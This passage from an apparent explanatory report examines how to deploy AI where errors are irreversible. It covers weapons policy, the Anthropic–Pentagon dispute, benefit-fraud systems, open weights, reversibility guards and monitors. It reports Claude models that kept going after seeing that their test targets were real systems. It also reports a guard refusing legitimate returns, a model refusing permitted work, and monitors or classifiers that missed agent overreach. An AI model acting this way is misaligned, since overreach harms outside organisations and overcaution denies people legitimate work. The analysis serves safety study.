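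The directive therefore relies heavily on people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. But the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, a Senate committee tried to make it more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, which would give them a chance to catch a mistake before impact. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets, and the department would collect data on failures and near misses, but these measures can only help to prevent later mistakes. The committee nevertheless urged the department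 to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The White House wants faster deployment. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that a presidential memorandum directed the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against any revision that shortens testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

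Part of the disagreement comes from the term "autonomous weapons", which has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. It can cover both a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that searches a city for people to kill. The gun fires at objects, and the crew could die if it had to wait for a person to approve each shot. The directive exempts such defensive systems from its senior-level review if an operator supervises them. The drone belongs to a different deployment region, where a mistake kills a person and there is often time to wait for approval.

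Nuclear launch is the extreme case. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and the harm would fall on millions of people, many of them in countries that had no part in the conflict. The tolerable failure rate would be too low to verify, because no country has ever been able to test its warning system on a real nuclear missile attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which an automatic response would have left him no time to do.

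Governments have therefore committed to keeping humans in control instead of setting an acceptable failure rate. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the US military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it would still allow AI to help select nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would ban. Human control over the launch also doesn't guarantee good information. A president could personally order a launch because an AI system had misread the radar.

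### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the defence department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical means to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

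In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department hadn't accepted. Amodei therefore presented reliability as the immediate obstacle. The standard for reliability is so high because failures can't be reversed, and Amodei had emailed the department about the grave consequences of a mistake.

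The department argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception. Amodei had agreed that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies, but said Anthropic could choose what to supply.

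Hegseth also warned that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. This is the department's best argument about safety, because stopping isn't always safe in war. A retailer can pause refunds for a day, but if a model stops while helping to defend a base, people there may die, and their deaths would be as irreversible as those from a mistaken strike.

The evidence supports only part of that warning. A model can refuse legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, although Anthropic helped resolve the problem. But undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems. The department also tests each new model before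 using it and can look for unwanted refusals then.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, District Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable and cited Hegseth's warning about shutdowns. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

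On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive. Any ruling will concern how the government may treat a supplier, and it won't establish how often a language model would choose the wrong target.

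### Decisions about benefits and liberty

A state that wrongly accuses someone of benefit fraud can repay the money, but it can't undo the months they went without it or give back a home they lost in the meantime.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits.

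Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government returned the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, or about A$260 for each person it had pursued. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. By then, a royal commission had heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the government pursued them for money.

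Michigan used its MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. When the state reviewed the accusations, it found that 85% of the 40,195 made by computer alone were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong, a much lower rate but still far too high. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

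Reliability was a problem in both systems, and caseworkers could have improved it by asking for payslips. But if the state collects first and investigates later, it can tolerate only a very low failure rate. Suppose one wrong demand in ten ruins a household, and a government would tolerate ten ruined households in a programme the size of Robodebt. It could then send wrong demands to at most 100 of 433,000 people, a failure rate of about 0.02%. If it collected only after someone had examined each person's reply, it could tolerate many more mistakes.

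In 2025, the British tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because border records suggested they had left the country for good. Some had returned by a route the records missed, such as flying to Dublin and driving home to Northern Ireland. HMRC apologised. It now checks payroll records first, which improves reliability, and gives families a month to reply before it stops any payment, which improves recoverability. A family that replies in time loses no payments, even if the border records are as wrong as before.

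None of these systems needed modern AI, but an AI agent that decided claims would pose the same problem. The agency can often solve it by changing its own rules, an option that doesn't exist for a missile.

An AI system has less room to act on its own when a mistake can put someone in jail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police need evidence besides a match before they can arrest anyone, so a wrong match can waste a detective's time without leading to an arrest.

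### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run, copy and modify the model without the developer's help. If the developer later finds that the model can help someone build a biological weapon, the developer can't recall the copies. Most victims of such a weapon would never have used the model.

A model's refusal rate on dangerous requests is a poor guide to this risk, because users can train the refusals away. Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). The developer therefore has to know whether the model has the dangerous ability at all.

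Here the task is the release, and a failure is publishing a model with dangerous abilities that the developer's tests missed. Suppose a developer publishes five models a year and will accept one such failure a century. Its tests can then miss dangerous abilities in at most one release in 500. To show that its tests are that reliable, the developer would need about 1,500 releases without a failure, which no developer has.

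Developers have tried several ways of reducing the risk. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, while watching for misuse. In 2025 it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. Its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even these copies stayed below the company's threshold for high risk, and OpenAI published the weights in August.

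Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

A developer can also keep the weights and run the model for customers on computers it controls. It can then cut off a customer who misuses the model, though it can't take back what the customer has already learned from it. Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026 through an initiative for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing government officials, and later extended access to government partners.

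Withholding weights has drawbacks too. With the weights, independent researchers can examine how a model works inside, check the developer's claims and repeat experiments after the developer has retired the model. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records there. Users also don't depend on a supplier that may withdraw or be forced out, as happened when federal agencies had to give up Claude within days of the president's order.

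Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant risk of releasing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools such as web search. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another prevents little harm. This is the right comparison for a single release, but if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, many small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody chose to accept.

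Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it independently, which makes it more likely that someone will find a fault. But the developer can't make everyone install the corrected version, and an attacker has good reason not to. Publishing is therefore a good choice for models whose likely harms are limited or repairable. For a model that could help kill thousands of people, the developer can instead give outside researchers supervised access to the weights, though their scrutiny is less independent because they need the developer's permission.

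### Making decisions easier to reverse

An organisation can often loosen the constraint by changing when a decision takes effect. The simplest way is to delay it, as with the three-day hold on legal demands. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for mistakes, and it does more harm when the matter is urgent. Three days make little difference for a year-old debt, but are a serious problem for a customer waiting to get stolen money back.

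A provisional decision takes effect in part. For example, the retailer's agent could block new orders above $100 on a suspicious account and close the account after 30 days unless the owner proves it's genuine. This lets an honest trader keep some of her business, but it also gives a fraudster another month of small purchases.

Waiting before stopping payments can cost little. British child benefit for a first child was £26.05 a week in 2025, so paying 23,500 one-child families for an extra month costs about £2.7 million. HMRC would lose that much only if every family had really left the UK and it recovered none of the money.

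An appeal protects people better if the decision has no effect until a reviewer has ruled on it, but it still protects only those who appeal. If 40 of 100 wrongly accused people appeal, and the reviewer corrects 90% of those cases, r is only 36%. People who are ill, or who can't understand the letter, may be the least likely to appeal and the most likely to suffer. An agency could review every serious decision without waiting for an appeal, but it would need more staff. Suspending decisions also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal, since they can keep the money in the meantime.

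Reserves let an organisation repair harm before it grows. The retailer could set aside cash to pay a wrongly blocked trader within a day, and keep enough trained clerks to take over if it has to switch the agent off. The money and some of the clerks' time will sit unused for most of the year. Reserves help only when they can replace what was lost, as cash can replace a week's sales.

When a human must make the decision, the system only proposes, and a person can reject a wrong proposal before it does harm. The Michigan figures show that involving staff isn't enough. The reviewer needs time, evidence the system didn't supply and the authority to refuse. If each case takes ten minutes, 100 cases a day take almost 17 hours, which is more than two clerks' full working days. That may use up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

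Insurance doesn't loosen the constraint, because it pays for a loss without undoing it. If a policy pays a trader $20,000 for a lost season, her customers may still have gone to a competitor for good, and r is unchanged. Insurance does replace a large, uncertain cost to the retailer with a premium. But when applying the expected-loss rule, the retailer should still count any loss to the trader that the payment doesn't cover.

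Insurance is still useful because it ensures that victims receive money even if the company goes bankrupt, and a premium that rises with permanent failures gives the company a reason to prevent them. Quick payment nearly restores a victim whose only harm is a small financial loss, but after a death the insurer can only pay someone other than the victim.

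## Keeping a running system inside its region

However carefully the retailer defines a region, some customers will send messages that fall outside it, and the payment system may fail halfway through a refund. To keep the agent inside its region, the retailer needs software that checks current conditions against the region and then lets the agent act, hands the case to a person, or stops.

Suppose a customer wants $40 back for a broken lamp. The software checks that the customer has proved their identity, the amount is at most $50, the payment system is working and staff are on duty. If all four conditions hold, the agent pays. If the refund is $60 instead, a clerk takes over. If the payment system is down, the agent stops issuing refunds and tells the customer when to expect an answer. The software has to run this check immediately before the payment, because a condition may have changed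 since the conversation began.

The software can enforce only conditions it can observe. For example, it can restrict refunds to accounts that are more than a year old and have had at most two previous refunds, but it can't restrict them to honest customers.

### Errors by the monitor

Many automated cars use a similar arrangement, which Salako and Muhammad (2026) call doer, checker and fallback in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. In the car's software, the doer proposes how to drive, the checker approves or rejects each proposal, and the fallback brings the car to a low-risk state after a rejection.

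The checker can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and its overall accuracy can hide either problem. If one refund in 100 falls outside the retailer's region, a checker that approves everything is right 99% of the time but misses every refund it should catch. Salako and Muhammad prove that a log that counts failures without recording their type can make a checker look more reliable than it is, even when the assessor tries to read it cautiously.

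Recording the type takes work. Engineers can see whether it was safe for the checker to let a car continue, but when the checker makes the car brake, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, often in a simulation. The retailer has the same difficulty with blocked refunds. It can give a sample of them to clerks who don't know the checker blocked them, and see how many the clerks would have paid.

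### When stopping causes harm

A safety stop that works for one car on a quiet street can be dangerous when a hundred cars do it on busy roads. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, China. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered the safety stops. There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

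A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

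In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, although some had other causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM, nearly an hour after the requests began to far exceed their usual volume.

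The stops did the most harm to people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service, because refusing new passengers doesn't clear the cars already in the road. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

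Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. The operator needs a plan for stopping the whole fleet as well as each car.

The retailer's agent should also stop safely, either by finishing the current task or by reversing the completed steps, as a saga does. It should stop accepting new tasks before conditions reach the edge of the region. For example, it could refuse new exchanges once the wait for a clerk exceeds 30 minutes.

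### The cost of waiting for a person

The power cut caused many Waymo cars to request help at once. Even a team that can answer 600 requests an hour, twice the usual number, will fall behind if a power cut raises the number to 900. After one hour, a new request waits 30 minutes.

Waymo introduced its confirmation rules early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having a power outage, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue of requests but relies more on the cars' own decisions. Waymo could instead limit the number of cars to what its staff can support in an emergency, but some cars would then sit idle on ordinary days.

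A quick answer from a person can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

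The fallback was less safe than staying stopped, because the worker's mistake set the car moving again. When a mistake could kill someone, an operator could require a second person to agree before the car proceeds. That would delay more cars, so it makes sense for school buses but not for every dark traffic light.

### Approval fatigue

A worker who answers hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them carefully. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, though, so users who read carefully would also approve most of them.

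Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier, which judges whether each command is safe, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had to read every request but caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to just 943.

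The testers were working in an environment made for the study, and might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, which it made the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Data from real use also favored the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is less conclusive because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

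Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore get less supervision than it planned.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The retailer could still make better use of a clerk's attention by asking her to approve one plan to refund everyone who received a faulty lamp, rather than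 300 separate refunds. Software could then check that each payment matches the plan.

### Approval by type of action

The retailer can also reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. In the sample of nearly a million agent actions described earlier, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that rate held for the retailer, a clerk would review about 8 actions in every 1,000. The actual number would be higher, because customer service involves many more messages to outsiders than programming does.

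In that sample, human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 73% of all the actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Requiring approval by type of action avoids this problem if a long task contains few irreversible steps.

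Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the mode sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching need no approval. Edits to files inside the project don't need it either, because the user can review them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

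In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a project hasn't necessarily agreed to delete its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

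A similar classifier from Cursor, another maker of coding tools, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations with the classifier on. Approval by type can therefore spare people most interruptions, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions get through.

### POLAR's reversibility score

POLAR, the guard from Kang and colleagues that blocks actions with a low reversibility score, is a more formal version of this idea. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. People write the rules for each tool in advance and assign the tool to one of five tiers, which are much like the reversibility classes described earlier.

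| Tier | Can the company undo the action? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes, another tool reverses it exactly | w, the rule-writer's confidence in the rule, up to 1 |
| T2 | Yes, as long as a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Partly, with a loss such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | No, it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | No, it affects the outside world, as an email does | 0 |

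A sequence's score is that of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the retailer's agent plans to change a delivery address, which it can reverse exactly, and swap an item for a small fee. If these steps score 1.00 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81 and passes. If the agent also plans to email the customer, a step that scores 0, the sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

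Because the overall score is the weakest step's score, nine reversible steps can't make up for one irreversible step. But this method ignores the number of steps, so twenty steps that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together, although each adds another chance for the recovery to fail. People set the weights by judgement and POLAR doesn't test whether the undo works, so the score isn't a probability of recovery.

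The threshold also affects how many decisions pass. Of 996 logged decisions where POLAR had found at least one possible way to recover, about 71% passed at a threshold of 0.80, and all would have passed at 0.50. On airline tasks alone, only 37% passed at 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Each model attempted 50 tasks three times in each domain, with and without the guard. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent completed its tasks.

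| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on airline tasks, but fell by up to 0.24 for the two strongest models on retail tasks. These averages exclude runs that ended in technical errors. When only matching pairs of completed runs were compared, the airline gain was clearly above zero for three models instead of four.

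The losses in retail probably arose because POLAR refused legitimate requests. It most often blocked returns and exchanges, which it classifies as affecting the outside world. These are a large part of what customers want from a retailer. The version in this test refused outright. Another version asks the user for consent instead, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted.

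Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody judged which of the 1,745 blocked actions would have done damage, so the gains and losses in reward don't show whether POLAR made the agents safer. An agent that often changes bookings wrongly may also earn a higher reward by changing fewer of them.

One of the researchers' tests supports that explanation. They removed every tier except T1, which contains no airline tools, so POLAR refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 rise with all the useful tiers in place. The detailed rules therefore had no measurable advantage over near-total refusal.

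The retailer can still use the tiers to decide which actions to send to a clerk, since a written rule lets the clerk see why the software stopped an action. The retailer should count how many harmful actions the rule stops and how many good ones it delays. It also shouldn't expect the rule to help a better agent as much. POLAR helped less with models that performed better without it, although six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

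### Testing the boundary itself

All of these mechanisms depend on the boundary being where the company thinks it is. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that this had not been true of some of its own cybersecurity tests. Claude models were told that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the machines to it. As a result, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

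Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the incidents. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

Only six of those runs were involved, so such incidents are easy to miss. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. The full review also overlooked a set of records, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

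In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had also concluded that the models were misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that a boundary is missing.

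Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused the external tests and then resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model which systems it may touch, and run a monitor that ends the test and alerts a person if the model goes outside those limits. They should also phrase the limits as instructions, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has connected the model by mistake, while a statement that it has no internet access would be false.

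A monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed one because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A record of network traffic would have shown a connection to the internet regardless of that conclusion.

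The retailer can apply the same lesson before a trial with simulated payments. An engineer should send a $1 refund to a company account and check with the bank that no money arrives. In the same environment, she should then check whether the agent stops or hands over as planned when she tries a $51 refund, switches off the simulated payment system, and sends the clerks more cases than they can handle. The retailer should repeat these tests, along with its reliability tests, whenever it changes the agent, its tools or its permissions.

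## How much safe operation justifies a wider deployment

After three months of refunds without a serious mistake, the retailer will want to give its agent more to do. It could let the agent do slightly more, monitor the results and restore the earlier limits if something goes wrong. This approach works for refunds, but not for legal demands, which nobody can take back.

### Why trial and error needs recoverable errors

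Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two possible actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and by then it cannot change the outcome.

Most theories of machine learning avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some assume the learner is returned to its starting point at regular intervals. Others compare each choice only with the best one still available, so a learner permanently trapped where every action earns equally little reward would count as performing perfectly.

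Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor it can ask for help. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point, minus the learner's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, regret grows with every step. A good learner's average regret per step shrinks toward zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

An earlier paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), considers only whether the learner avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In that paper, regret is the mentor's chance of completing all the tasks without a catastrophe minus the learner's chance. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the learner's is 90%, the regret is 0.09.

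The learner in that paper can ask the mentor what to do in the current case and apply the answer to similar ones. The paper assumes that the risk this adds is at most proportional to the difference between the two cases. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot.

Even this isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its tasks becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the tasks accumulate, even if the mentor never would. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks, divided equally among 10,000 kinds so different that an answer about one is no help with another. Each kind has one safe action and one with a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. If the agent asks about 1,000 kinds and guesses on the rest, it will take the unsafe action on about 450,000 tasks,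 and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout will be about 1 in 77,000.

This agent could have learned every safe action by asking 10,000 questions, about one for every 100 tasks. But in the proof, the number of kinds grows faster than the number of questions, so most kinds always remain unexplored.

The paper therefore also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known family simple enough to learn from examples. A clerk who approves every refund below some fixed amount follows such a rule. For some families, the proof also requires that no adversary can pick the exact cases. The learner mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's rule. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the case is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. It also asks at random now and then to improve its guess. As the number of tasks grows, both the regret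 and the share of tasks on which it asks approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to learners that must also earn rewards.

These guarantees concern the very long run. If a single number describes each case, the 2025 limit on the share of tasks on which the learner asks a question falls to about 3% after a million tasks, ignoring constant factors. If describing a case takes ten numbers, the limit is still 53% after a million tasks, and reaching 3% would take about 10³³. The guarantees also require the learner to judge perfectly how familiar each case is. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

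The retailer can still borrow the basic method. When it widens the region, clerks can decide the unfamiliar cases first and hand each kind to the agent once they have handled enough examples. Ordinary software should determine which cases are unfamiliar, because Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent's own confidence is often a poor guide. The clerks also need to be good at the job. Regret is measured only against the agent's mentor, so an agent that copies a careless clerk's mistakes would still score zero regret.

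### How many miles would prove a car safe

When serious failures are rare, it can take a very long record to prove a system safe without any further argument. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to RAND, a US research organisation, so even tens of thousands of deaths amount to a low rate per mile. In 2013, the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe.

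Robotaxi companies had each driven about 5 million miles in San Francisco when Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that declaring victory at that point was like getting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon (Koopman, 2023, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*).

Other evidence can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates that 69 million miles are enough if engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. That confidence might come from simulations and simple backup systems that engineers can check thoroughly.

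Raising confidence in the car's safety from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the driving record has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. If the engineers are wrong about the car's safety, the fault is hardest to detect when the car is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver. A car that is 100 times as safe as people is about 2.1 times as likely as this slightly more dangerous car to complete 69 million miles without a death, so that record would be enough.

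Engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million miles without a death, more than the rule of three requires. By the same method, the engineers who started with 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles in total if one person died along the way.

If the retailer is already 90% confident that its agent fails on less than 0.01% of refunds, it needs about 830 refunds without a failure, instead of 3,000, to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. It must base that confidence on evidence other than those 830 refunds, or it will count them twice.

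A clean record is also weak evidence about hazards too rare to have occurred. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that such hazards can be common together. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous situation, each arising once every 100 million miles on average. About 18 of them will be missing from 100 million miles of data. After that, the cars will meet one of those 18 about once every 5.4 million miles.

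### The confidence horizon

A company can widen a deployment without proving that the system will be safe forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. When a new type enters service, regulators need only enough confidence to cover the few aircraft flying in, say, the first six months. If those months pass safely, the longer record can support a larger fleet for the next six.

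Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this idea into a calculation in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their confidence horizon is how much longer a system with a clean record can operate before the probability of no mishap falls below a required level. A mishap is whatever event the company most wants to avoid. For the retailer, it could be a payment above the refund tool's $50 cap. A few lines of ordinary software enforce the cap, so engineers might reasonably believe that this code has no faults.

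Let P be the probability, judged beforehand, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it has such a fault, each task has some unknown probability q of a mishap, and the probability that the system completes its first T tasks without one is x = (1 − q)ᵀ. If the company now plans kT more tasks, the probability that a faulty system completes both the past and the future tasks without a mishap is xᵏ⁺¹.

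By Bayes' rule, the chance that the planned tasks will pass without a mishap, given that the past ones did, is

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

The company doesn't know q, so it doesn't know x either. It uses the value of x between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest chance of success. Averaging over several possible values of q can't give a lower chance than this. The table shows the calculation for a P of 90% and a k of 5.

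| Chance that a faulty system would have had a clean record so far (x) | Chance of no mishap in the planned tasks |
|---|---|
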